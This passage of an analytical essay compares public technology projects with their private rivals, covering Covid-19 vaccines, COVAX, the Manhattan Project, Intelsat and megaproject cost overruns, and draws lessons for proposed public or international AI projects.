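Even the higher figure is small compared with what governments later paid for doses, yet neither company could have made its vaccine without this research. Companies also had to be ready to use it. In *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, Okuyama (2022) compared Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. Moderna and BioNTech, the paper found, had already done years of technical work and human trials for other diseases.

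### Oxford, Gamaleya and Sinopharm

Other vaccines came from developers with closer ties to the state. The University of Oxford designed one with mostly public and charitable money and licensed it to AstraZeneca, which promised not to profit from it during the pandemic. The Russian government owns the Gamaleya institute, which developed Sputnik V, and Sinopharm is a Chinese state company.

| Vaccine | Days from sequence to first injection | Days from sequence to first authorisation | Efficacy in the main early trials |
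|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 65 | 342 | 94% |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 103 | 326 | 95% |
| Oxford and AstraZeneca | 103 | 354 | 70% |
| Gamaleya | 159 | 213 | 92% |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | 109 | About 190, for limited emergency use | 78% |

The efficacy figures measure protection against symptomatic illness. They come from trials that differed in country, volunteers and the definition of a case, so small differences between the figures mean little.

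Russia and China authorised their vaccines first only because they did not wait for phase 3 results. President Putin announced the approval of Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 people. Its developer, Gamaleya, had started injecting volunteers three months after Moderna, so the early approval reflects a more permissive regulator rather than faster research.

Gamaleya reported 92% efficacy for Sputnik V, close to that of the mRNA vaccines, but outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published results, and the developers did not release the underlying data when asked. The World Health Organization never approved the vaccine. Its two doses used different viruses, and producers struggled to make enough of the second, so many foreign customers waited months for second doses.

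Sinopharm used an old method, growing the virus and killing it with a chemical. China had too few infections at home for a phase 3 trial, so the company ran one in the Middle East. The trial included few older people, who were most at risk, but the WHO approved the vaccine in May 2021. By the end of that year China had given about 2.8 billion doses at home, nearly all from Sinopharm and a private Chinese company, Sinovac. A state company with a familiar technology could produce on an enormous scale, but it also had a protected market, because China never approved the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine for general use on the mainland.

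Oxford's trial was larger and more open than Gamaleya's, but it had problems. Some volunteers got half the intended first dose by mistake, and the vaccine appeared to work better in them (90%) than in those who got the full dose (62%). The US trial then stopped for more than six weeks while investigators looked into a volunteer's illness. Several countries later restricted the vaccine because of rare blood clots.

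Oxford and AstraZeneca did very well on cost and reach, though. Their vaccine cost only a few dollars a dose and kept for six months in an ordinary refrigerator, while Pfizer's initially had to be stored below −60 °C if kept for more than five days. AstraZeneca and its partners, above all the Serum Institute of India, supplied about 2.5 billion doses in 2021, compared with about 3 billion made by Pfizer and BioNTech and about 800 million shipped by Moderna. A public university had designed one of the world's most widely used vaccines, but it needed companies to manufacture it.

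### COVAX and the contest for doses

COVAX was a looser consortium than ITER. The WHO ran it with Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, a fund for research on epidemic diseases. Its founders hoped that rich and poor countries would pool their money, order from many developers and share the doses according to population. They aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but COVAX had delivered about 900 million by then.

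COVAX started with too little money. Rich governments could sign contracts in mid-2020 with funds they already had, while COVAX had to ask donors first. By the end of the year it had raised about $2.4 billion for poorer countries, less than the United States had promised Pfizer and Moderna for the first 200 million doses. Companies gave priority to customers who had ordered early, and who often paid more.

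Rich countries also weakened COVAX by buying vaccines on their own. Britain and Canada, for example, joined it but made separate deals with manufacturers. By April 2021 the United States had ordered 1.2 billion doses, enough for about 650 million people, or roughly two and a half times its adult population. The strategy that made Warp Speed likely to succeed left fewer doses for other countries. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, bought 51% of the doses sold in advance.

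The effects were already visible in February 2021. By then Israel had given more than 78 doses per 100 people, while Cambodia, Pakistan and Bolivia had each given fewer than 0.1, according to *How Did We Get Here*.

COVAX then lost its main supplier when India restricted vaccine exports in March 2021 as infections surged at home. COVAX had planned to rely heavily on AstraZeneca doses from the Serum Institute, and India did not resume deliveries to the programme until November. Donations from rich countries filled part of the gap, but often came at short notice, with doses close to expiry. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses, about two years later than planned.

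Many poor countries would probably have received even less vaccine without COVAX. But a consortium can bargain well only if its richest members buy through it, and COVAX could not make them.

### Who controlled the Moderna vaccine

The US government had more influence over Moderna than COVAX had over any manufacturer, but it gained little lasting control over the vaccine. The government's contracts with five developers, though not Pfizer, let it have another manufacturer take over if a company went bankrupt or chose to stop production, but not if the company raised its price. Officials told GAO that competition between vaccines would make price gouging unlikely.

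Co-owning a patent could have given the government a stronger position, because a co-owner of a US patent can normally license it to others without the other owner's permission. The NIH said that three of its scientists, Barney Graham, John Mascola and Kizzmekia Corbett, had helped Moderna's staff invent the vaccine's mRNA sequence. Moderna disagreed and in 2021 named only its own employees as the inventors in its patent application. It dropped the application that December, which left the dispute unresolved.

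The NIH had a clearer claim to the stabilised spike protein, which it had patented with university partners before the pandemic. Moderna agreed to license that patent in December 2022 and paid $400 million. The payment was larger than the $337 million that Lalani and colleagues traced to research before the pandemic, but small compared with Moderna's sales.

Even full co-ownership of the mRNA sequence might not have produced many extra doses in 2021, because another manufacturer would also have needed Moderna's know-how, suitable factories and trained staff. Co-ownership would have mattered more later, when supplies were plentiful and the argument was about price.

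The United States paid Moderna $15.25 a dose for its first order and $26.36 in 2022. Moderna and Pfizer then planned to charge $110 to $130 once the government stopped buying, although outside estimates put the cost of making a dose at $1 to $3. The planned increase of nearly 400% led a Senate committee to question Moderna's chief executive (Ramachandran, 2023, *If Left Unchecked*). By then the two companies had earned more than $100 billion from their Covid-19 vaccines (Medical Xpress, 2023).

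The NIH lost scientists too. By the end of 2022 Graham had retired from the agency, Corbett had moved to Harvard and Mascola had joined a private company, ModeX.

### American vaccine programmes since 2023

The first vaccines protected well against severe disease, but protection against infection faded within months. In 2023 the US government started Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme to develop longer-lasting vaccines and nasal sprays or pills that might stop the virus where it enters the body. It used much of Warp Speed's method, backing several developers and technologies.

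It lacked Warp Speed's steady political support. After the administration changed in January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) halted or ended many of its contracts.

Vaxart, a company developing a vaccine pill, had an award worth up to $460 million for a trial of 10,000 people. HHS froze the work in February 2025, let it resume in April and stopped most of it again in August, according to BioSpace's *HHS Freezes Vaxart’s Oral COVID-19 Vaccine, Again*. The trial continued at about half its planned size. Bastian reports good safety results from its first 400 volunteers in *Bumper Month of Clinical Trial News to Ring Out This Vax Series*, and Vaxart expects results from the remaining 5,085 by the end of 2026.

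Other developers did worse. In April 2025, HHS ended its award to GeoVax, which was testing a vaccine for people with weak immune systems. The company has since dropped the vaccine from its list of projects, and one volunteer told Bastian that GeoVax no longer considered it viable in the United States. Codagenix could have received up to $389 million for a nasal vaccine, but GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health research, found that the government had committed only the first $10 million. Elsewhere, by the summer of 2026, Gylden Pharma had finished recruiting for a small trial of a vaccine against a wider group of coronaviruses, and CyanVac had completed a mid-stage trial of a nasal vaccine.

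HHS also withdrew support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones, though it let a few late-stage contracts finish. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". His criticism is fair about how long they prevent infection, but it omits their main benefit, which was preventing hospital admissions and deaths.

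In the same year the government launched its own vaccine programme, Generation Gold Standard. NIH (2025) describes it as in-house development of universal vaccines against influenza and coronaviruses, made from whole viruses killed with beta-propiolactone, a chemical Sinopharm also used. The government owns and runs the entire platform, so it would avoid the ownership disputes it had with Moderna.

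HealthDay reports that the department moved $500 million to the programme from money meant for next-generation Covid-19 vaccines, apparently without the usual scientific review. It scheduled trials of universal flu vaccines for 2026 and hopes for approval in 2029, an ambitious date given that scientists have tried for decades to make one. The programme also spends a large sum on a single technology, a risk that Warp Speed was designed to avoid. If killed-virus vaccines do not give broad protection, the government will have fewer alternatives in development than it had in 2024.

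## Projects shielded from private rivals: the Manhattan Project and Intelsat

Unlike the Covid-19 vaccine developers, who all knew that somebody else might finish first, the builders of the atomic bomb and the first global satellite network had no private rivals. The US government had either hired the companies that might have competed or kept them out. People still often cite both projects as models for a public AI programme.

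### How the Manhattan Project jumped the queue

In the summer of 1942, a new US Army unit called the Manhattan District took over the effort to build an atomic bomb. The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts the total cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. The Apollo Moon programme also peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but that was 2.2% of federal spending, because the federal budget was smaller relative to GDP than it had been during the war.

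Money could not buy everything the project needed, because factories were already full of war orders. The War Production Board gave each programme a priority rating, and manufacturers had to schedule orders by rating. From September 1942, the Manhattan District could put a special AAA rating on an individual order when a lower one would not get it delivered in time. To avoid attracting attention, it kept its general rating level with that of other war construction, and this rating did not reach AA-1 until July 1944. In its own history of these ratings, the Manhattan District (1947) said of the project's top priority that "without it, the project could not have succeeded".

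The project also pursued several technical approaches at once, much as Operation Warp Speed later did with vaccines. The Manhattan Project had no rival's results to learn from, so it needed its own alternatives. A report that President Roosevelt approved in June 1942 named four possible ways to make the explosive material. The Army then built plants for enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and for plutonium at Hanford, Washington.

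### Where 120,000 workers came from

At the peak, contractors employed about 120,000 people on the Manhattan Project, most of them to build or run the plants. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) points out that the usual figure of 125,000 counts only people employed at one time. Many workers quit and were replaced, so the total who ever worked on the project was higher.

The personnel volume of the Manhattan District's history describes how the government found workers for the project. In 1943, public employment offices in the southern states began sending labourers to the project's contractors before telling them about any other job, and the government later extended this system nationwide. Workers who left while their employer still needed them could be shut out of other jobs for 60 days. When Oak Ridge and Hanford were short 2,500 electricians, the War Department and the electricians' union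 arranged for other employers to lend electricians for 90 days each. Officials could also take machinists from companies doing other urgent war work, even if those companies objected.

Pay still affected whether workers joined and stayed. In August 1943, the chemical company DuPont, which was building Hanford, cut the working week there from 58 to 48 hours against the advice of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Electricians and steamfitters, who now took home less money, began leaving at a much higher rate. Groves ordered a 54-hour week, after which fewer people left and recruitment improved.

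The Army found its scientists largely through other scientists. It signed contracts with universities where leading physicists already worked, including Chicago and Berkeley. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recruited many colleagues in person. According to *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985), they gathered in early 1943 to join what they believed was a desperate race with Germany. Britain sent scientists too. The project also asked draft boards to leave its young researchers in their jobs, and by August 1945 it had individually picked more than 3,600 scientists and technicians for its military unit.

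University scientists probably received the largest raises on the Manhattan Project. They had given up academic freedom, long holidays and outside fees, and they now worked beside industrial scientists who earned more. Officials thought some of their demands were excessive but met them because the project could not succeed without these people. The government could afford to be generous partly because wartime wage controls limited what other employers could offer.

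### Companies ran the plants

The government funded the Manhattan Project and set its goal, but companies did much of the work. DuPont built and ran Hanford, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge. DuPont filled many senior posts with its own engineers and managers, who, unlike the Army and the universities, had experience building large chemical plants.

The main industrial contracts were cost-plus, and DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar. DuPont had no plans to sell plutonium, and it handed Hanford over to General Electric in September 1946. A company with its own nuclear business to protect might have been much less willing to lend its best people and then leave.

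### The legal monopoly came after the bomb

During the war, the Manhattan Project's only rivals were other states, and none came close to building a bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Germany was not much closer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning.

Congress gave the state a legal monopoly only afterwards, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the sole owner of all fissionable material, whoever produced it, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. It also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making the material or for nuclear weapons, and provided compensation for the owners. The Commission could still hire companies to run its plants, and private laboratories could do small-scale research.

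A short history by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls the result a "virtual government monopoly". The law came a year after Hiroshima, so it cannot be why the United States built the bomb so quickly. It also could not bind other countries, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 because it wanted private money and competition to help develop nuclear power. The government had built a weapon without a private industry, but nuclear power was a product for ordinary customers. According to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat. 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry on the law, companies could now own nuclear plants, obtain more patents and see technical information they needed. They could also use nuclear fuel, though the government remained its legal owner until 1964.

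### Why the missing market matters

No company was raising private money to build an atomic bomb, because nobody could sell one to the public. A physicist who turned down the Manhattan Project could teach or join another war programme, but there was no rival bomb company to offer him shares. The project did compete with shipyards and aircraft factories, and the government had to use its priority system to overcome that competition, but those businesses also relied on government orders.

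Wartime labour controls had done much to keep staff on the Manhattan Project. Once the controls ended, the nuclear laboratories began poaching scientists from one another, and by March 1946 a committee of university representatives was recommending higher pay and better terms. More than 10,000 people left the project in September 1945 alone, but this is not good evidence of trouble keeping staff, because many were plant operators and the government was closing some of the plants.

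A government could spend 0.4% of GDP on AI today and still have to compete for researchers with companies that already sell AI products and can offer staff a share of the profits. Groves did not face that competition when he ran the Manhattan Project.

CERN, the model for the "CERN for AI" proposals, shows that a public laboratory can attract excellent scientists for decades without wartime powers. It has around 2,500 staff and more than 10,000 visiting researchers, most paid by their home universities and institutes. The visitors come to use the world's most powerful particle accelerator, which no company has a commercial reason to copy. CERN was less successful at keeping work that had a market. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, but he left for MIT in 1994, and companies elsewhere built most of the web industry.

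### How Intelsat got started

Satellite communications did have a market, and AT&T was ready to serve it. The company handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, and in 1960 it told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. In 1962 it launched Telstar, which relayed live television across the Atlantic.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that the Kennedy administration feared an AT&T monopoly that would serve only rich countries. It also wanted to reach the developing world before the Soviet Union did, and to win a quick victory in the space race. In August 1962 Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. Comsat was a private company with a public mandate. Telephone companies, including AT&T,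 held half its shares and the general public held the other half, while the president appointed three of its 15 directors. It raised $200 million from investors in 1964, about $2 billion in today's money.

That August the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, the consortium that would own the satellites. Members put in capital, paid for the capacity they used and earned a return on their investment. Some governments took part directly, while others chose a telecommunications company to represent them, as the United States did with Comsat.

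Each Intelsat member's investment and votes depended on its use of the system, or at first its expected use. The United States started with about 60% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. For important decisions it needed another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days, the additional votes needed for budgets, contracts and launches dropped to 8.5 points, and the Europeans could no longer block a decision. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

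Comsat managed the system but paid private manufacturers to build the satellites. Members hoped for contracts in proportion to their investment, but their companies won contracts only if they could compete on price and quality. Unlike ITER or the European Space Agency, Intelsat could therefore choose the best supplier, which was usually American.

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, launched in April 1965, and the network covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. That was fast for a consortium only five years old, but Comsat had ordered Early Bird before the members signed their agreement, and the US government had already developed much of the technology and the rockets.

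The Europeans had accepted American control partly because the arrangement was temporary. A permanent treaty that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and required Comsat to hand over management by 1979.

### How the United States protected Intelsat

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), which took effect in 1973, sets out the aim of "a single global commercial telecommunications satellite system". The American government had already been working to prevent a second system.

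The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) allowed the United States to refuse satellite technology or launches to any country whose plans conflicted with the single Intelsat system. The White House's *NSAM 354* (1966) put a similar condition on American help with European rockets. These threats were powerful because Western Europe could not yet launch a large communications satellite itself.

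This policy affected Symphonie, a French and German satellite launched on an American rocket in 1974. The United States agreed to launch it only on condition that France and Germany did not use it to compete with Intelsat. The dispute helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which later took much of the United States' launch business.

The treaty itself gave Intelsat weaker protection. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, to check that the two systems would not interfere and "to avoid significant economic harm to the global system". Intelsat's assembly, in which each country had one vote, then had six months to respond. But it could issue only a recommendation, so a government willing to offend the other members could go ahead. For domestic systems, members had to consult only about technical compatibility, and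 military systems were exempt.

The clause therefore worked only as long as the most powerful members wanted it to. For the first decade, the United States did.

### PanAmSat, fibre and privatisation

American companies applied to compete with Intelsat in 1983, and President Reagan agreed to allow it the following year. The Federal Communications Commission gave the first conditional approvals in 1985, arguing that new systems would encourage innovation and lower prices. Each company needed a foreign government to authorise its service and join the consultation with Intelsat. A restriction meant to limit the harm to Intelsat kept the new companies from connecting their satellites to the public telephone network, so they had to sell mainly to broadcasters and businesses with private networks.

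PanAmSat, founded by the television executive René Anselmo, launched the first private international satellite in June 1988. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened the same year, and over the next decade cables took most of Intelsat's telephone traffic between major cities. Cables probably hurt Intelsat more than PanAmSat did, which at first could not carry ordinary calls.

Intelsat found it hard to respond because it had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. Suppose it carried 90 circuits on a busy route at a cost of $10 each, and 10 circuits to remote countries at $60 each. A single price of $15 per circuit would cover the total cost of $1,500. A competitor that served only the busy route could charge $12 and make a profit. If Intelsat matched that price everywhere, it would lose $300. Otherwise, it could lose the busy route and have to charge the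 remote countries $60.

Intelsat cut its prices, which helped poorer countries. But rich members had less reason to support a consortium that gave others cheap service when private companies could meet their own needs. The United States also lost its main political motive for supporting Intelsat when the Cold War ended. Intelsat moved five satellites to a new company, New Skies, in 1998, became a private company itself in 2001, and bought PanAmSat in 2006.

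A small treaty organisation, ITSO, still tries to protect its members' shared rights to orbital positions and radio frequencies. According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026), members have lost several of these positions in recent years. In the latest case, the government responsible for registering a position asked to cancel it four days before stronger protections took effect. Even with a treaty, the members have struggled to preserve public rights in a system that a private company runs.

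### Good design or no competition?

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that Intelsat is "proof of concept" for a multilateral project to build an important commercial technology, and argue that it served both the United States and its allies better than an American system would have. They recommend considering an "Intelsat for AGI", an international project to build AI that matches the best human experts at almost all economically useful tasks, but they do not claim that such a project would be desirable.

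Their evidence includes the speed of Intelsat's launch and its near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The speed is good evidence for the design, because the founders kept the first negotiations small and put off the hardest disputes, and Comsat could buy satellites without dividing the work among the members. The near-monopoly is much weaker evidence, because American policy was meant to produce it.

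| Possible competitor | What held it back | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Congress gave the job to Comsat | It bought Comsat shares |
| European governments | They depended on American rockets and technology | Eutelsat launched its first satellite in 1983 |
| Private American companies | The US government did not allow them until 1984 | PanAmSat launched in 1988 |
| Undersea cables | The US government pressed AT&T to prefer satellites | Fibre crossed the Atlantic in 1988 |

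The Soviet Union, which the United States could not exclude, set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Its small size doesn't show that Intelsat would have beaten a serious competitor, because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic and the country had little reason to build a large international network.

Competing with AT&T would have been a much harder test for Intelsat. MacAskill and Hadshar think AT&T's system would probably have been the fastest way to connect the United States and Europe. AT&T planned to use many satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Intelsat instead chose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and made it cheaper for poor countries to connect. Intelsat might well have lost a race to be first, while still offering something that AT&T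 had little commercial reason to build.

Intelsat also seems to have been a reasonably sound business, since it survived the competition that Reagan allowed in 1984. In 1995 it had over 135 member countries and 24 satellites. But competition made it much harder to charge everyone the same price and keep the rich members interested. I think Intelsat built its network so quickly mostly because it was well designed, but was able to run it on public terms for so long mostly because it had no rivals.

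An AI consortium could copy Intelsat's voting rules and competitive contracts fairly easily, but its protection from rivals would be much harder to reproduce. In the 1960s the US government could hold back a competing satellite system because it controlled the rockets. Private companies already lead in AI, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge, so a government would have to restrict them to shield a public project.

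## When public projects kept their lead and when they lost it

Most of the public projects began ahead because governments paid for the work before companies could expect a profit from it. Whether they kept that lead depended on the rival and on how winning was defined.

| Project | State's role | Private rival | Led at the start | Leads now, or led at the end | Meaning of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
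| Human genome | Consortium did the work | Celera | Consortium | Near tie on the draft, then consortium | Finishing first, terms of use |
| Ariane | Consortium paid for development | SpaceX | Ariane | SpaceX | Cost |
| Space Launch System (SLS) | NASA paid contractors cost-plus | SpaceX | Neither | SLS on sending a crew round the Moon, SpaceX on cost | Finishing first, cost |
| ITER | Consortium is building it | CFS, Helion | Public laboratories | Undecided, though CFS has the earlier schedule | Finishing first |
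| Operation Warp Speed | Funder and buyer | Pfizer and BioNTech, in part | Moderna, with US support | Pfizer and BioNTech, by a week | Finishing first |
| COVAX | Consortium bought doses | None, but rich governments bid against it | Rich governments | Rich governments | Terms of use |
| Manhattan Project | Army paid, companies ran the plants | None | US government | US government | Finishing first |
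| Intelsat | Consortium owned the satellites | AT&T, then PanAmSat and cable companies | Intelsat | Private companies | Terms of use |

The genome consortium is the only public project that clearly beat a company free to compete with it, and Ariane is the clearest case of one that lost. Hardly any project kept its lead by holding on to the best people and equipment. The Manhattan Project came closest, because the government kept the plants and made itself their only legal owner.

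### Six possible explanations

A public project should be safest when only the state would pay for the result. The Manhattan Project fits this best, since no company could have built a business on the bomb. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, point out that the government agency that funded the bomb was also its user, and that the programme ended once it had met its technical goal. David Hart and Richard Lester, quoted in Boston Review's *Back down to earth*, add that the technology had to work only a few times and that cost hardly mattered.

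The genome case fits worst, because Celera did have customers. At its peak, about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions subscribed to its data, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. Agres's *Dueling Databases* puts its subscription earnings at hundreds of millions of dollars. Celera still closed the service in 2005 and gave its data to the public database. One reason may be that the consortium had to finish the genome only once, whereas Ariane had to compete for every satellite launch.

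If both sides can buy the same machines, the one behind should find it easier to catch up. The genome race fits this pattern well, since the public consortium nearly matched Celera's output with sequencers from Celera's parent company. Ariane fits it worst, because SpaceX made many of its own parts and so didn't depend on buying what Ariane's builders used. Better equipment is also little help to a project already committed to an older design, as ITER was with its magnets.

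Private rivals can use published research freely, which should help them catch up, and in fusion it did. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) built on decades of public experiments without giving anything up. The Human Genome Project fits this pattern least well, because its consortium released its data for free every day and still ended up setting the terms of use.

Openness could also hurt a rival, since posting sequences early made genes harder to patent. The drug company Merck had used a similar tactic in 1994, when it announced a project to publish gene fragments, partly because one executive feared that broad patents would obstruct later research. *The Bermuda Triangle* reports that Robert Waterston's laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences for the project by August 1995. Free data undercut Celera because Celera sold data, but it would not undercut CFS in the same way because CFS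 wants to sell electricity.

**Pay and employment.** Companies can offer shares and higher salaries, so public projects should lose staff to them. The best evidence that pay matters comes from the Manhattan Project, where electricians left Hanford faster when shorter hours cut their earnings, even under wartime labour controls. The Human Genome Project again fits the explanation worst. Celera offered shares but needed only a small team, and the public consortium kept enough people to finish. Most of the other evidence concerns a few well-known scientists and managers, so this explanation is the hardest to test.

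How a consortium's members divide the work seems to affect its speed more than how many governments have to agree. ITER best fits the idea that too many governments make consortia slow, but its members also each make parts that must fit together. Intelsat, which fits that idea worst, bought whole satellites from the best bidder. It covered the world within five years of its founding and later had more than 135 members.

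The genome laboratories could also work on separate stretches of DNA without waiting for one another, and they could discipline slow partners. Waterston recalled that data a laboratory had not posted "didn't count" towards the reference sequence, and the largest centres could push slower ones aside. ITER's members have no such way to discipline one another. Projects run by a single government can also be slow, as NASA's SLS was.

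Intelsat best fits the idea that public projects keep their lead when the law excludes rivals. It held a near-monopoly while the US government kept competitors out, and it lost ground after 1984. The Space Shuttle fits worst, because the American policy that favoured it did not bind Europe, and Ariane took much of the market. The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence than it seems, because Congress did not create the legal monopoly until after the war.

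Two factors together best explain which public projects kept their lead, namely whether anyone else would pay for the work and whether the state could exclude competitors. The state did not need to exclude anyone when there were no other customers. When there were, exclusion worked only while the state controlled something every competitor needed, such as rockets. Neither factor explains the genome consortium's success, which probably owed more to having a single endpoint and a product that cost almost nothing to copy.

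### How often large projects go to plan

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has assembled the best-known data on their outcomes. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) describes a database of more than 16,000 government and business projects of 23 types. In *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48% of projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and delivered the promised benefits.

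The last figure probably rests on far fewer than 16,000 projects, because few projects have records of their benefits. In 2021, Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester used a sample of 2,062 public projects with data on both costs and benefits, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021).

The 48% figure may also make megaprojects look better than they are. Flyvbjerg's earlier overview, *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), reports that nine out of ten megaprojects exceed their budgets. The newer database includes many smaller projects, and nearly half of the 11,011 with comparable cost data are in IT. The results vary widely by type:

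| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

IT has a higher average overrun than aerospace but a much smaller share of projects more than 50% over budget, because a few disasters can raise the average sharply. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute solar power's good results to its identical, repeatable parts, whereas most nuclear plants are one-offs. Some of the cases fit that pattern. Both sides of the genome race repeated a standard operation millions of times, while ITER's builders are making a single machine with many parts that nobody had made before.

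Fusion power plants have no proper base rate, because nobody has built a fleet of them. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) calls this the central difficulty in forecasting their costs from past projects.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticized an early study of 258 transport projects that later became part of the database. They disputed its claim that low estimates came from a mixture of optimism and deception, and they argued that the sample did not represent transport projects in general. They also wanted to measure overruns from the budget at contracting, which usually comes after the decision to build.

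The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on the starting date used to measure it. If a government approves a project at $1 billion, signs contracts for $1.3 billion and ends up paying $1.4 billion, the overrun is 40% measured from the approved budget but only about 8% measured from the contract price. As Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) argued in their reply, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, the approval date is better for judging whether the government knew what it was agreeing to, though the contract date is fairer to the contractors.

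The reply conceded that the sample was unrepresentative but argued that this made the projects look better than average, since managers have reasons to hide bad results. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily check it because many of the organisations that supply data insist on confidentiality. The reply also argued, less convincingly, that any sample is large enough once a result is statistically significant. Significance makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not correct for a skewed sample.

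### Whether private megaprojects do better

The data offer little evidence that private megaprojects keep to their budgets better than public ones. The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023) concludes from the database that businesses misjudge costs and risks as often as government agencies do.

*What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) offers a direct but much smaller test, comparing 15 bridges and tunnels by owner. The four private projects went over budget by 34% on average, the eight under ordinary public ownership by 23%, and the three run by state-owned companies by 110%. The gap between private and ordinary public ownership could easily be due to chance. State-owned companies may have done worse because they face less public scrutiny than a ministry and less competition than a private firm, but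 three projects are too few to establish that. In urban rail, state-owned companies did better than other public owners.

The same study found stronger evidence that slower projects run further over budget. Each extra year between the decision to build and the opening was associated with a cost overrun 4.6 percentage points higher, although project length explained only about 12% of the variation in overruns.

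Views on partnerships between governments and companies also differ. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, favours them in *Study: Public-Private Partnerships Superior in Cost, Time*. A witness told Canada's parliament that such partnerships look cheap at first but fail more often, leaving the government to pay more (openparliament.ca).

Private companies may still have an advantage in high technology. An overrun is measured against the original budget, so a company can exceed its budget by as much as a government does and still build the same project for less. SpaceX delivered its first cargo years late but still changed the launch market.

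### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Eight cases are too few to separate six explanations. Even if each explanation were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, most of which have never occurred. Several factors also changed together. For example, fibre-optic cables were about to take much of Intelsat's telephone traffic when the United States let companies compete with it.

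People also remember these projects because of how they ended, so a list of famous public successes is a sample chosen by outcome. Conclusions drawn from such a sample may not hold for other cases. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes took the arguments of three respected studies with this weakness and tested them on cases chosen without regard to outcome. The conclusions changed each time.

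Public projects have a worse record in less selective lists. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines six American programmes: communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, supersonic airliners, breeder reactors, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Linda Cohen told an interviewer that only the satellites had clearly paid off, though she also considered solar cells a technical success. She called the other four programmes failures because the government continued them after learning that they probably would not work. Her example was the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee (Michaud, *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*). The case for it had collapsed by 1975, but the government kept trying to build it for another eight years and cut other reactor research to help pay for it. Later energy projects seem to have gone somewhat better,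 according to *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (2017), by the Washington think tank ITIF.

Some public projects never started. *Fusion divided* (2024) describes a CERN scheme for joint European fusion research that failed in 1958. Anyone who looks only at the consortia that formed will overestimate how easily governments agree.

Failed companies are even easier to forget. Rocketplane Kistler is remembered largely because NASA had chosen it alongside SpaceX. Suppose 20 companies each have an independent 10% chance of overtaking a public project. There is about an 88% chance that at least one will succeed, and if one does, people will later tell its story, even though each company was likely to fail. The 10% should matter to an investor, but a government that wants to stay ahead should care about the 88%, because one successful rival is enough to end its lead.

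Almost all the private rivals also had public help. Celera used the consortium's data, SpaceX had NASA's money and advice, and CFS came out of a publicly funded laboratory at MIT. Moderna received $25 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2013, when it had no product to sell. AT&T may have come closest to challenging a public project with its own money, but Congress gave the job to Comsat before anyone could see how AT&T's network would perform.

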